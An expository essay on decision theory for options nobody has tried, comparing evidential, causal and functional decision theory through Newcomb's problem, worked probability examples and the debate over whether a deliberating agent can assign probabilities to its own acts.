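# Decision theory for options that have never been tried

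## Which probabilities a decision needs, and what a track record supplies

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The standard rule is to weigh the possible results of each option by how probable they are if the agent takes it, and to choose the option that comes out best on average. In ordinary life, these probabilities come largely from experience. A commuter knows how often the early train runs late, and a doctor knows roughly how many patients recovered on a drug. For some options there is no such experience, because the agent has never taken them or because nobody has. Which probabilities the rule requires matters a good deal for those options, and decision theorists have disagreed about it for more than fifty years.

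A decision problem has four parts. The *options* (or *acts*) are what the agent can choose to do. The *states* are the ways the world might be, so far as they affect the result. Each combination of an option and a state yields an *outcome*, and a *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants that outcome. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She would have more fun if she didn't study, but she thinks she is far more likely to pass if she does.

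| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| Don't study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities in its row, each multiplied by the probability beside it. Studying comes to (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and not studying to (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so she should study. It would be wrong to argue that she shouldn't study because she would have more fun that way whether she passes or fails, since the probability of passing depends on what she does. Everyone in the debate accepts this, but they disagree about what kind of dependence counts.

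In *evidential decision theory* (EDT), any dependence that shows up in the agent's conditional probabilities counts. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σ P(x|a) · U(x), summed over every outcome x,

where U(x) is the utility of x and P(x|a) is the probability of x on the assumption that the agent takes a. A rule that gives P(x|a) for every outcome is an *outcome model*, and the probabilities in the student's table are a small one. An EDT agent picks the option with the highest V. Arif Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, defends the theory and boils it down to a line of advice: do whatever you would most like to learn that you are going to do.

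In *causal decision theory* (CDT), only what the option would bring about counts. David Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, complained that the non-causal theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His alternative starts from *causal hypotheses*. Each one, K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend on what it does now. The student might entertain one on which she passes only if she studies, another on which she passes regardless, and another on which she fails whatever she does. The expected utility of an option is then

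EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(K & a), summed over every causal hypothesis K.

CDT weights each causal hypothesis K by its unconditional probability, P(K). If the weights were instead P(K|a), the probability of K given that the agent takes a, the formula would give V(a) again. EDT and CDT can therefore disagree only where taking the option would be evidence about which causal hypothesis is true. Where K leaves the outcome partly to chance, CDT still needs an outcome model, because U(K & a) is then an average over outcomes x, weighted by P(x|K & a). Brian Skyrms wrote his version of CDT this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*.

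### Newcomb's problem

The standard case of disagreement is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed the choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

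Suppose, with *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that the agent is 95 per cent confident of finding the million if it takes one box and 5 per cent confident if it takes both, and let utility be proportional to money. Then

V(one box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

V(both boxes) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

and the EDT agent takes one box by a wide margin. It would do the same with a far weaker predictor. At these stakes, anything more accurate than 50.05 per cent is enough.

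In CDT there are two causal hypotheses, that the box is full and that it is empty, and nothing the agent does now can affect which is true. Write q for the probability that the box is full. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever q is. One-boxers point out that people who reason this way nearly always end up with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that those people could never have won the million, because their box was empty before they began to deliberate. The debate continues. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) describes realistic set-ups in which a predictor merely exploits statistical patterns, and argues that the agent should take both boxes in those cases. He accepts one-boxing only where the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts.

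Under *functional decision theory* (FDT), an agent chooses as if selecting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent takes one box because the predictor's model of the agent contains the same procedure, so the prediction depends on the same output.

### Two quantities in one record

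Newcomb's predictor has a *track record*, a set of cases in which someone took an option and the outcome was observed. The record informs two estimates. How often people took one box is evidence about the *act probability*, P(a), the probability that the agent will take option a. How often the opaque box was full when they did is evidence about the outcome model, P(x|a).

A predictor's high overall success rate does not settle how accurate she is about each kind of chooser, though the two are easily confused. Suppose 1,000 people have faced the choice and 990 of them took both boxes. The predictor, knowing that most people do this, predicted two-boxing every time. She was right in 99 per cent of cases, but all ten one-boxers opened an empty box. An agent who takes its outcome model from these frequencies should value one box at nothing and both at $1,000, so even EDT favours taking both.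 Neal traces this point to Isaac Levi, who made it in 1975. Neal therefore states the problem with the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, and leaves open how many there are of each.

The act probability does not appear in the formula for V(a), but a calculation can still depend on it. A conditional probability is usually defined as a ratio, P(x|a) = P(x & a)/P(a), so an agent who starts from a joint distribution over acts and outcomes needs P(a) to extract an outcome model. In CDT, the act probability can enter through P(K). With the figures above, the probability that the box is full is 0.95 × P(one box) + 0.05 × P(both), which is 0.5 if the agent thinks the two acts are equally likely. If it gives itself only a 10 per cent chance of taking one box, the probability drops to 0.14, and the CDT values fall from 500,000 and 501,000 to 140,000 and 141,000.

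The ranking stays the same in that case, but it can change in others. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a case in which the agent may take one of three boxes, which are red, green and transparent. The transparent box holds £100. If the predictor foresaw red, she put £120 in the red box and £130 in the green. If she foresaw green, she put £90 in the red and £70 in the green. If she foresaw transparent, every box holds £100. An agent who finds the three predictions equally likely values red at about £103 and the others at £100, so CDT favours red. But as the agent becomes confident that it will take red, it should become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and then green looks better by £10. The ranking has changed only because the act probability has. Even so, CDT does not strictly need act probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce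 has argued that a causal decision theorist can allow them without relying on them, since an agent may simply hold a view about K.

FDT also requires a model of what depends on the output of the agent's procedure, and a long track record would not be enough to determine that model. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a general method for learning such dependence from observation and experiment, and they consider this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

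### Four kinds of missing record

An *untried option* is one with no track record, and it matters whose record is missing. Novelty is also easily confused with two other problems that can affect familiar options. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines a walker who comes across a shrub and considers eating a berry. It is a blueberry, but for all the walker knows it might be a poisonous tutsan berry. Small changes to this example separate the cases.

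*The agent has not tried it.* The walker has never eaten from this kind of shrub, but plenty of villagers have. She can use statistics from their experience if she is similar enough to them for those statistics to apply. Participants in Newcomb's problem are in the same position, since on Neal's account each probably faces the boxes only once.

The shrub is a new hybrid and nobody has tried its fruit, so there is no observed frequency to use. P(x|a) has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the chemistry of the fruit or from what related berries do to people.

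*The agent is sure it will not take the option.* Another walker has eaten thousands of blueberries and recognises the shrub, so her model of what would happen if she ate the fruit has a strong track record. But she has promised the fruit to a friend and is certain she will leave it alone. Her act probability is therefore zero, and P(x|a) is undefined because its definition divides by that probability. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their statement of EDT, exclude such options from consideration. The problem does not come from novelty, since the blueberries are familiar to her, and a diner can be almost certain to order a dish that was added to the menu this morning.

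An untried option may have outcomes that nobody can list. The walker may suspect that the berry could affect her in ways she has never heard of. The sum in V(a) runs over every outcome x, and she has no complete list. Steele and Stefansson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, treat this as limited awareness and stress that an agent cannot control which contingencies it is aware of at a given time. The walker could add an entry for "something else", but she would have to assign it both a probability and a utility without knowing what it is.

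Whether an option is untried also depends on how one describes it. The walker has never eaten a berry from this shrub, but she has eaten small blue berries. Schwarz warns against descriptions that contain facts the agent does not know. If the option is "eat a blueberry", the probability of tutsan poisoning is close to zero, so the danger has almost no effect on the calculation. A track record can mislead her in the same way. A lifetime of harmless blueberries is an excellent record for eating blueberries, but she can knowingly choose only to eat whatever is growing on this shrub.

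### Probability without a frequency

An option that nobody has tried has no record of how often it succeeds, but its success can still have a probability. Ahmed illustrates this with the racehorse Red Cadeaux, who had never run in the Melbourne Cup before 2011 and had never raced against Dunaden, one of his rivals that year. His other races had been in widely varying conditions and against varying opposition. Ahmed's bettor is nonetheless 75 per cent confident that Red Cadeaux will win and 25 per cent confident that Dunaden will. She assigns a utility of 8 to winning with Red Cadeaux, 10 to winning with Dunaden, and 0 to losing. Betting on Red Cadeaux therefore has an expected utility of 0.75 × 8 = 6, and betting on Dunaden has one of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, so she can decide between them.

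Her 75 per cent is a *subjective probability*, a measure of how confident she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic way to put a number on it. A person's probability for an event is p if p is the price at which she would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, with price and payoff in units of utility. Defining probability as observed frequency instead has awkward results. A coin that is never tossed would have no probability of landing heads, although a coin that is never measured still has a diameter, and a coin tossed only once would have a probability of either 0 or 1, however fair it was.

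Frequencies still matter as evidence. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses notation that distinguishes them from an agent's expectations. E(U|A=a) is the average utility among the members of a population who actually take a, and E(U|A=a; M) is what an agent with the subjective model M expects that average to be. A track record is evidence about the population, but the agent has to choose by its own model, which it can have even without a track record.

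It is easy to have a probability model, although the rules of probability exclude some. A bettor who was 75 per cent confident in Red Cadeaux and 40 per cent confident in Dunaden would pay 1.15 for a pair of bets that can never return more than 1, since only one horse can win. But a bettor at 20 and 80 per cent is as coherent as Ahmed's bettor at 75 and 25, and with the same utilities she should back Dunaden, which has an expected utility of 8 against 1.6 for Red Cadeaux. The advice changes when confidence in Red Cadeaux passes five-ninths, and coherence does not determine whether her confidence should be above or below that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that coherence is a very weak test, which someone could pass while being certain that one particular sentence rules the universe.

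So a subjective probability needs grounds, and for an untried option they must come from outside its own record. One old proposal is to assign the possibilities equal probability until there is evidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of another success after N successes in a row is (N+1)/(N+2), which is one half when N is zero. By that rule, the new hybrid berry is as likely as not to be harmless. But if the walker divides the possibilities into harmless, mildly toxic and deadly, and treats those as equally likely, the probability that it is harmless falls to a third. Because the probability depends on how she divides the possibilities, it is a poor reason to eat the berry or to leave it.

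A probability is better grounded when it is tied to something in the world. A person can defer to an expert, as most people do with a weather forecaster, or to a known physical chance. Frank Ramsey, who did much to establish the subjective view in the 1920s, tied confidence to how often a habit of forming opinions leads to true ones. If someone infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, he thought, their confidence should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. This works even if nobody has eaten that particular toadstool, but it requires a class to put the toadstool in, and there are always several. The toadstool may also be small and grow under birches, and the proportion of unwholesome specimens could be different in each class.

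## Does evidential decision theory need a distribution that nobody has?

An agent can have a probability for the outcome of an option that nobody has tried, as long as it has grounds from elsewhere. Jonas Moss thinks evidential decision theory needs more than that, and that the extra requirement is a strong reason to reject it. He has some sympathy for CDT. EDT, in his view, would be wrong even in a world where correlation and causation never came apart. His argument has four steps:

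1. To use EDT, an agent needs a joint distribution p(a, x), which gives the probability of every combination of an act a and an outcome x.
2. Acts are often unique, and perhaps usually. Nobody has done that kind of thing before.
3. A unique act has no natural distribution p(a, x).
4. So the agent has to "bootstrap" one before it can use the theory at all.

The product of step 4 is a *bootstrapped prior* (unrelated to the bootstrap in statistics), a joint distribution that the agent builds from assumed act probabilities and an outcome model. Moss considers an easy way to build one when the outcome is certain. Suppose an engineer knows from a machine's wiring diagram that its button lights a lamp, though nobody has pressed it yet. She could assign all the probability of pressing the button to the case where the lamp lights. Moss objects that this introduces unnecessary probabilities, since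 the engineer already knew what the button does.

One reply was that a distribution can cover acts that nobody has done. Moss then clarified that he meant there is no *obvious* distribution. He argued that EDT requires more information than the effect of the act, and that the effect ought to be enough.

The reply is right about step 3. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes how one could obtain a natural distribution by watching similar agents face the same decision, recording what each one observed, chose and gained, and estimating the probability of each level of utility given the choice. Nobody can do this for a unique act, but a degree of belief does not need such a record. As *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* explains, an act in EDT is a proposition like any other, so the engineer can have a degree of belief that she will press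 the button whether or not anyone has ever pressed it.

The lack of data is as much a problem for CDT as for EDT. A causal decision theorist facing a unique act has no record of its effects either, and must get P(K) and the outcome model from general knowledge. If EDT has a special problem, it must come from the act probability in p(a, x).

### When the act probability cancels

Suppose the agent goes ahead and builds the joint distribution. It picks an act probability q(a) for each option and an outcome model m(x|a), and multiplies them:

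p(a, x) = q(a) · m(x|a).

EDT uses this distribution only after conditioning on an act, so the agent divides by the total probability of a, the sum of p(a, x′) over every outcome x′:

p(x|a) = q(a) · m(x|a) / Σ q(a) · m(x′|a) = m(x|a).

Every term in the sum contains q(a), and the values of m(x′|a) add up to 1, so q(a) cancels. Any positive number would have done. (Zero would leave 0/0, which is a separate problem.)

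Suppose a walker finds a new hybrid berry, and what she knows of related fruit makes her 70 per cent confident that it is harmless. If she thinks she is 50 per cent likely to eat it, the joint probability of eating it and coming to no harm is 0.35, and the conditional probability of no harm if she eats it is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. If she thinks she is 1 per cent likely to eat it, the joint probability is 0.007, and the conditional probability is 0.007/0.01, which is again 0.7. She could therefore have made up the probability of eating it without affecting her choice.

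Step 1 of the objection therefore overstates what EDT needs. The agent needs a distribution over outcomes for each option, but does not have to combine these into a single distribution. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020) gives each act a that the agent contemplates a distribution P_a over what would follow, and the agent performs the act whose distribution it likes best. In the paper's diagram, the agent chooses the act, and only the outcome is random. For the engineer, P_a assigns probability 1 to the lamp lighting, so V(a) is the utility of a lit lamp and depends only on the effect of the act.

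Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* set out EDT, regarded this as normal. As an agent deliberates, the probabilities it assigns to its possible acts change, and the probability of the act it settles on ends up near 1. Jeffrey points out in *Decision* that the probability of the outcome given the act ordinarily stays the same. A student's confidence that she will study may rise from 30 to 90 per cent over an evening, while her chance of passing if she studies stays at 90 per cent. He calls this constancy *rigidity* and suggests that it shows the agent is treating the act as a cause of the outcome.

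### When one hypothesis predicts both the act and its outcome

The cancellation relied on a single outcome model. An agent may be unsure which of several models is right, and those models may also give different probabilities that the agent will act.

A climber is looking at a rock face that nobody has attempted. She values reaching the top at 1 and failing at 0, and she could instead take a familiar route, which is worth 0.4 for certain. She is unsure of her own temperament and finds two hypotheses equally likely. On H1 she is cautious, meaning that she seldom goes up new faces but prepares well when she does. On H2 she is reckless.

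| | H1: cautious | H2: reckless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability that she attempts the face | 0.02 | 0.18 | |
| Probability of success if she attempts it | 0.9 | 0.2 | |
| Hypothesis true and she attempts it | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Hypothesis true, she attempts it and succeeds | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.027 |

Her probability of success, given that she attempts the face, is 0.027/0.10 = 0.27. The attempt would be strong evidence that she is reckless, raising the probability of H2 from 0.5 to 0.9, and reckless climbers mostly fail. EDT therefore favours the familiar route. If she were equally likely to attempt the face under either hypothesis, the attempt would be no evidence about her temperament. Her probability of success would then be (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.55, and EDT would favour the new face.

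Write q_h(a) for the act probability under hypothesis h and m_h(x|a) for the outcome model under h. Then

P(x|a) = Σ P(h) · q_h(a) · m_h(x|a) / Σ P(h) · q_h(a), with both sums over the hypotheses h.

If q_h(a) is the same for every h, it cancels as before. If it varies, any common factor still cancels, but the ratios between its values affect the result. Replacing 0.02 and 0.18 with 0.1 and 0.9 makes the climber five times as likely to attempt the face but leaves her probability of success at 0.27. So she needs to know how much likelier she would be to go if she were reckless than if she were cautious, but not how likely she is to go overall. With the example's other numbers fixed, the attempt beats the familiar route only if a cautious version of her would make it more than two-fifths as often as a reckless one. In the table, that ratio is one-ninth.

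Jeffrey applies the same formula to a historical case. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the idea that a gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop cancer, and that smoking itself doesn't cause the cancer. Jeffrey's smoker gives herself a 0.3 chance of having the bad version of the gene. People with the bad version continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. Her probability of cancer is then 0.093 if she continues and 0.025 if she quits, even though quitting doesn't reduce anyone's risk on Fisher's hypothesis.

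### Where the act probabilities could come from

The climber might refuse to predict her own choice, and assign a probability of one half to each option whatever her temperament. Indifference about outcomes gives results that depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities, and this use of indifference has the advantage of avoiding that. If she counts the attempt as two options, by the ridge and by the gully, her probability of attempting the face rises to two-thirds under both hypotheses, so it cancels just as one half did.

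But equal act probabilities are a substantial assumption here. The climber believes that a reckless person would attempt the face nine times as often, and to apply indifference, she must ignore that belief. CDT also gives her 0.55 at the outset, because she cannot now change her temperament and CDT therefore weights H1 and H2 by their unconditional probabilities. An evidentialist who equalises act probabilities whenever the evidence is unwelcome is in effect using CDT. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues more generally that if both camps may justify their probabilities however they like, the difference between EDT and CDT disappears.

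*Egan and Agents* contains a more principled proposal for equalising, which modifies EDT for cases where the agent can see in advance that its act would be misleading evidence. In an example from the philosopher Huw Price, Coco loves chocolate and suffers from migraines. Chocolate does not cause migraines, but the bodily state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate. On the usual understanding of EDT, Coco should abstain. Under the proposal, Coco holds the bodily state fixed, notices that abstaining could not change it, and calculates with "fictive" conditional probabilities that are the same for both acts, so Coco eats the chocolate.

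The same paper keeps EDT's ordinary verdict in a case from Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and would like to, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Here the hidden trait, being a psychopath, determines whether pressing would kill him. The climber's case is closer to Paul's than to Coco's, because recklessness would affect the outcome of the attempt but not of the familiar route. So this precedent gives her little reason to equalise.

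Past behaviour is a better source. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) studies agents that act many times. All of these agents treat past actions as evidence about a hidden state, and evidential agents treat future actions the same way. Suppose the climber has had ten earlier chances at comparable unclimbed faces and turned them all down. A cautious person would do that with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, and a reckless person with probability 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.14. Her probability of being cautious rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. If she now conditions on making the attempt, it falls to about 0.40, and her probability of success comes to 0.48, which is better than the familiar route.

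She still has no record of what happens when she climbs a new face, but her refusals have been enough to reverse the ranking. The calculation assumes that each refusal came from her temperament. If it was raining on all ten days, she has learned very little about herself.

By the time she chooses, the climber also knows how her deliberation has gone so far. Joyce (2009) examines this kind of evidence in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, using another of Egan's cases, Murder Lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Thirty per cent of people in her position have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Seventy per cent of those with the lesion have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. People without the lesion never miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10, and refraining 0. The unconditional probability of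 the lesion is 0.3, so the value of shooting is initially 4 under CDT. The probability of the lesion given that she shoots is 0.75, so the value of shooting is −5 under EDT.

Joyce argues that the initial CDT figure is not yet a reason to shoot. When the agent notices that she prefers shooting, she learns something about what she is likely to do, and hence about the lesion. He describes two ways to update on this. With *free* updating, she changes her act probability and keeps the probability of each state given the act fixed. With *constrained* updating, she keeps the probability of the act given each state fixed and adjusts the probabilities of the states to fit her new act probability.

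The two methods can give the climber different probabilities of success. Suppose her reasoning raises her probability of attempting the face from 10 per cent to 14. Under free updating, her probability of success if she goes stays at 0.27. Under constrained updating, she can reach 14 per cent only if her probability of being cautious falls from 0.5 to 0.25, which lowers her probability of success to about 0.23. If her probability of attempting the face instead falls below about 5.5 per cent, constrained updating raises her probability of success above 0.4, and the attempt starts to look better than the familiar route when she has almost given it up. Joyce thinks the constrained method fits Murder Lesion better, but says he has no principled argument against the free one. So it isn't clear how an agent should use the evidence her own reasoning gives her. Philosophers also disagree about whether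 she may predict her choice at all. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, derives limits on an agent's prior probabilities from a principle against cycles in choice, modelled on the principles that Russell and others adopted to deal with logical paradoxes.

Introspection sometimes makes the probabilities of the act under each hypothesis irrelevant. Ellery Eells defended EDT by arguing that an agent can often feel the inclination through which a hidden cause works. Vassend discusses this reply under its usual name, the "tickle defense". Suppose that temperament affects the climber's choice only through a thrill she gets from looking at the face, that reckless people are nine times as likely as cautious people to feel it, and that everyone who feels it is equally likely to go. Once she has noticed the thrill, her probability of being cautious is already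 down to 0.1. The act probabilities are then the same under both hypotheses, so they cancel, and the act gives her no further evidence about her temperament. EDT and CDT both give 0.27.

### Whether the dependence is a defect

Without such a thrill, the climber's EDT value still depends on the ratio of her act probabilities. The simplest defence of EDT is that the value should depend on this ratio. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that someone who wants to know how much utility an act would get them needs to look only at worlds where they perform it. The probability of a causal hypothesis K in those worlds is P(K|a). Given that she goes up the face, the climber's probability that she is reckless is 0.9. A friend who shared her beliefs and heard only that she had set off would put her chances at 0.27, and it would be odd for her to set off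 believing they were 0.55.

A causal decision theorist will answer that setting off doesn't make the climber reckless. This answer is good for Fisher's smoker. Jeffrey calculates that if she found out which version of the gene she had, her probability of cancer would be the same whether she continued or quit, and she would prefer to continue either way. Quitting gives her better news about her gene, but knowing which version she had wouldn't change her choice. The answer is weaker for the climber, who would attempt the face if she knew she was cautious and take the familiar route if she knew she was reckless. She therefore has a practical reason to want evidence about her temperament, whichever theory she holds.

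She has to think about act probabilities under CDT too. If she follows Joyce's constrained method, the attempt's initial CDT value of 0.55 makes her lean towards it, which makes her less confident that she is cautious. The attempt's value then drops until it equals the familiar route's 0.4, at which point she is about 13 per cent likely to make the attempt.

Jeffrey himself came to distrust problems of this kind. He points out that the conditional probabilities in a Newcomb problem are enough to fix the probability of the act, whereas a normal decision leaves that probability for the agent to settle. The climber's table fixes the probability of her act at 10 per cent, and it is no higher than 18 per cent on either hypothesis. Jeffrey concludes that Fisher's smoker has no decision left to make and can only discover a fact about herself. That seems too strong, because many people who know that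 few others in their position ever change career or move abroad still have to decide whether to do so.

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, tries to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory. He proposes that beliefs about causes constrain the conditional probabilities EDT uses, and that this is part of what causation is. Both theories would then recommend taking one box in the most supernatural versions of Newcomb's problem and give the causalist's answer in realistic cases. If he is right, an agent who fully understood the effect of an act would already have the probabilities EDT needs, and Moss's complaint about extra information would no longer apply. Most causal decision theorists would reject the premise, since they hold that an act can be evidence for things it does nothing to bring about.

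Without Price's proposal, a narrower version of Moss's complaint still holds. EDT needs more than the effect of the act when some hypothesis predicts both the act and its outcome. Whether the effect "ought to be enough" in those cases is the long-standing dispute between EDT and CDT, and it arises as much for familiar acts such as smoking as for new ones. The extra information is harder to get when nobody has tried the option. Nobody has counted how many cautious and reckless climbers go up this face, so the ratio has to come from comparable climbs or from a theory of temperament.

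But the climber may not need an exact ratio. Jeffrey allows his smoker to have no definite probability for the gene, and represents her beliefs by the set of all distributions that agree on the other numbers. The climber can likewise consider every ratio she finds plausible. If all of them are below two-fifths, she should take the familiar route, and if all of them are above it, she should attempt the face. If they range from one-ninth to one, the attempt is worth anywhere from 0.27 to 0.55, and EDT cannot rank it against the familiar route until she knows more about what sort of person attempts unclimbed faces.

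## Can a deliberating agent assign probabilities to its own options?

The climber's EDT calculation relied on a prediction of how much likelier she would be to attempt the new face if she were reckless. Some philosophers think an agent should not predict its own choice while it is still making it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that an agent gives none of its current options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Most defenders allow that other people can predict the agent's choice, and that the agent can predict choices it will make later. But if the strong thesis is right, an agent that is still choosing has no joint distribution over acts and outcomes, not even a bootstrapped one.

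### Betting on one's own act

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that betting prices cannot measure a person's probability for her own act, because she can make herself win the bet. Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with an agent who prefers B to A and would switch to A only for an extra gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 nets her 5 if she does A, so she should take it and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but nets her only 2, so she should decline it. Her betting rate is supposed to be the ratio of price to payoff at which a bet stops being worth buying, and here there is no such ratio.

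Levi's argument does produce a betting rate, but one that leaves the agent with no choice to make. Suppose she prefers a to b and someone offers her a bet on a. She now has four options, since she can do either act with or without the bet. Doing a and taking the bet is at least as good as the other three as long as the price is no higher than the payoff. Her fair price for a bet that pays 1 is therefore 1, and if probabilities are betting rates, she must be certain that she will do a. Levi also accepts a weak thesis, that an act she is certain not to do is not an option for her. It follows that b was never an option, so a theory of rational choice had nothing to rule out.

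Rabinowicz read Levi and Spohn as claiming that an agent who has probabilities for her own options contradicts herself. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi replied that neither of them had claimed this. He held that the agent can coherently have such probabilities, but that they are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. She should not use them to calculate expected values, as she uses her other probabilities, because the principles of choice would then never rule out any option. Levi also corrected the weak thesis to say that the agent must regard each option as a serious possibility, which it can be even if its probability is 0.

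Critics reply that probabilities are not always betting rates. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake panicking. The bet would destroy the confidence it was meant to measure, but he had that confidence before the bet was offered. Joyce similarly replied to Levi in 2002 that act probabilities are not incoherent just because they are difficult to measure (quoted at length in Liu and Price 2019, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*).

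Rabinowicz adds that Levi's agent is willing to do a and take the bet together, which doesn't show that she would take the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but would not accelerate if he doubted that he would swerve. Levi answers that while the agent is still choosing whether to do a, she never faces the bet by itself. Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for her options, and concludes that probability and betting are less tightly connected than Levi assumes.

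Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal act probabilities in principle. The agent agrees to a price of 90 for a bet that pays 200 if she does A, without any idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. Buying is worth 200 · P(A) − 90 to her, and selling is worth 90 − 200 · P(A). If she judges the deal by its worse side, she will accept only when both values are zero, so P(A) is 0.45. Since she doesn't know which side she will be on, the deal gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. Rabinowicz concedes that real agents would nearly always have some inkling of which side they would get, so this would not work as a practical test.

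Hájek gives a separate answer to Levi's worry about vacuous principles, which is that an agent can be certain she will choose rationally without knowing which option is rational. She deliberates to find out, and until she has, the inferior options remain possible as far as she knows. Even after deliberating, an agent who is sure she will order the red wine is still able to order the white.

### Gaps and onlookers

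Hájek also thinks the strong thesis has strange consequences. Suppose a diner believes at noon that he is 50 per cent likely to order red wine tonight. When he starts to consider the wine list at seven, the strong thesis implies that he no longer has this probability, although he has learned nothing that counts against it. Bayesians normally hold that probabilities should change only in response to evidence. Other propositions lose their probabilities too. A man deciding between Italy and Iraq for a holiday knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he cannot have a probability for going to Iraq, he cannot have one for her worrying either.

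Hájek finds it especially odd that onlookers may predict a choice but the person making it may not. A friend can predict the diner's order from his past orders. The diner has more evidence than the friend, because he knows about those orders too and can also feel which way he is leaning. Hájek imagines someone who learns a great deal about an unnamed agent's options and habits, predicts what the agent will choose, and then discovers that he is the agent. On the strong thesis, his prediction would have to disappear at that moment.

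Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. In their example, a detective called Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she came across new evidence, and now she is pacing the garden, working out what it means. Reporting her confidence as 75 per cent would be misleading, and no other figure is right yet. A satnav that is recalculating a route is in a similar state. A constable who has not seen the new evidence has no such gap, which shows how an onlooker can have a probability that a better-informed person temporarily lacks. Liu and Price regard deliberation as the same sort of process, in which an agent updates her view of what she will do.

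The comparison makes credence gaps less alarming, but it doesn't show that deliberation must produce them. Marple might keep the 75 per cent in mind as a provisional figure, and Liu and Price admit that whether to call it a credence is partly a matter of terminology. They also take an argument from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your beliefs. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering what is worth doing.

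They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning, the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He answers the first question by deciding and the second by predicting. After a week of failed predictions, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. While he is answering the first question, he cannot treat the second as a separate question about his habits, because he can settle it only by deciding whether to have toast.

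Liu and Price therefore defend a narrower thesis than the strong one. They hold that while an agent is choosing, she cannot base a probability for her act on evidence about what she is likely to do. She can still come to know what she will do by making up her mind, and she can have partial leanings on the way. Vavova's commentary on Hájek also describes the disputed view as one about using evidence or predictions of one's own choice. Hájek's onlookers are less of a problem for this version, because the diner and his friend can both come to know what the diner will order, the friend from past orders and the diner by deciding.

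This seems right about the act at hand. People do have good reason to study their own records, but usually to predict later choices. Someone who has abandoned every previous diet should think about that before buying a year's supply of diet meals. Frank Ramsey noticed this case in 1929, and said that a person who asks "Shall I be able to keep it up?" treats his future self as someone else.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the idea that even a fully informed outside observer cannot always predict a free agent who does not choose at random. For example, the agent might hear every forecast in time to do the opposite, and be determined to do so.

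### Whether act probabilities have any use

Spohn also had a simpler argument, that act probabilities contribute nothing to a choice because an agent picks the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Rabinowicz replies that an agent that already has these probabilities would need a reason to discard them. He also thinks they can save effort, since an unattractive option that the agent will probably reject deserves less thought. Using them this way is risky with untried options, because an agent that seldom thinks about what it is unlikely to do may never notice that a new option is better.

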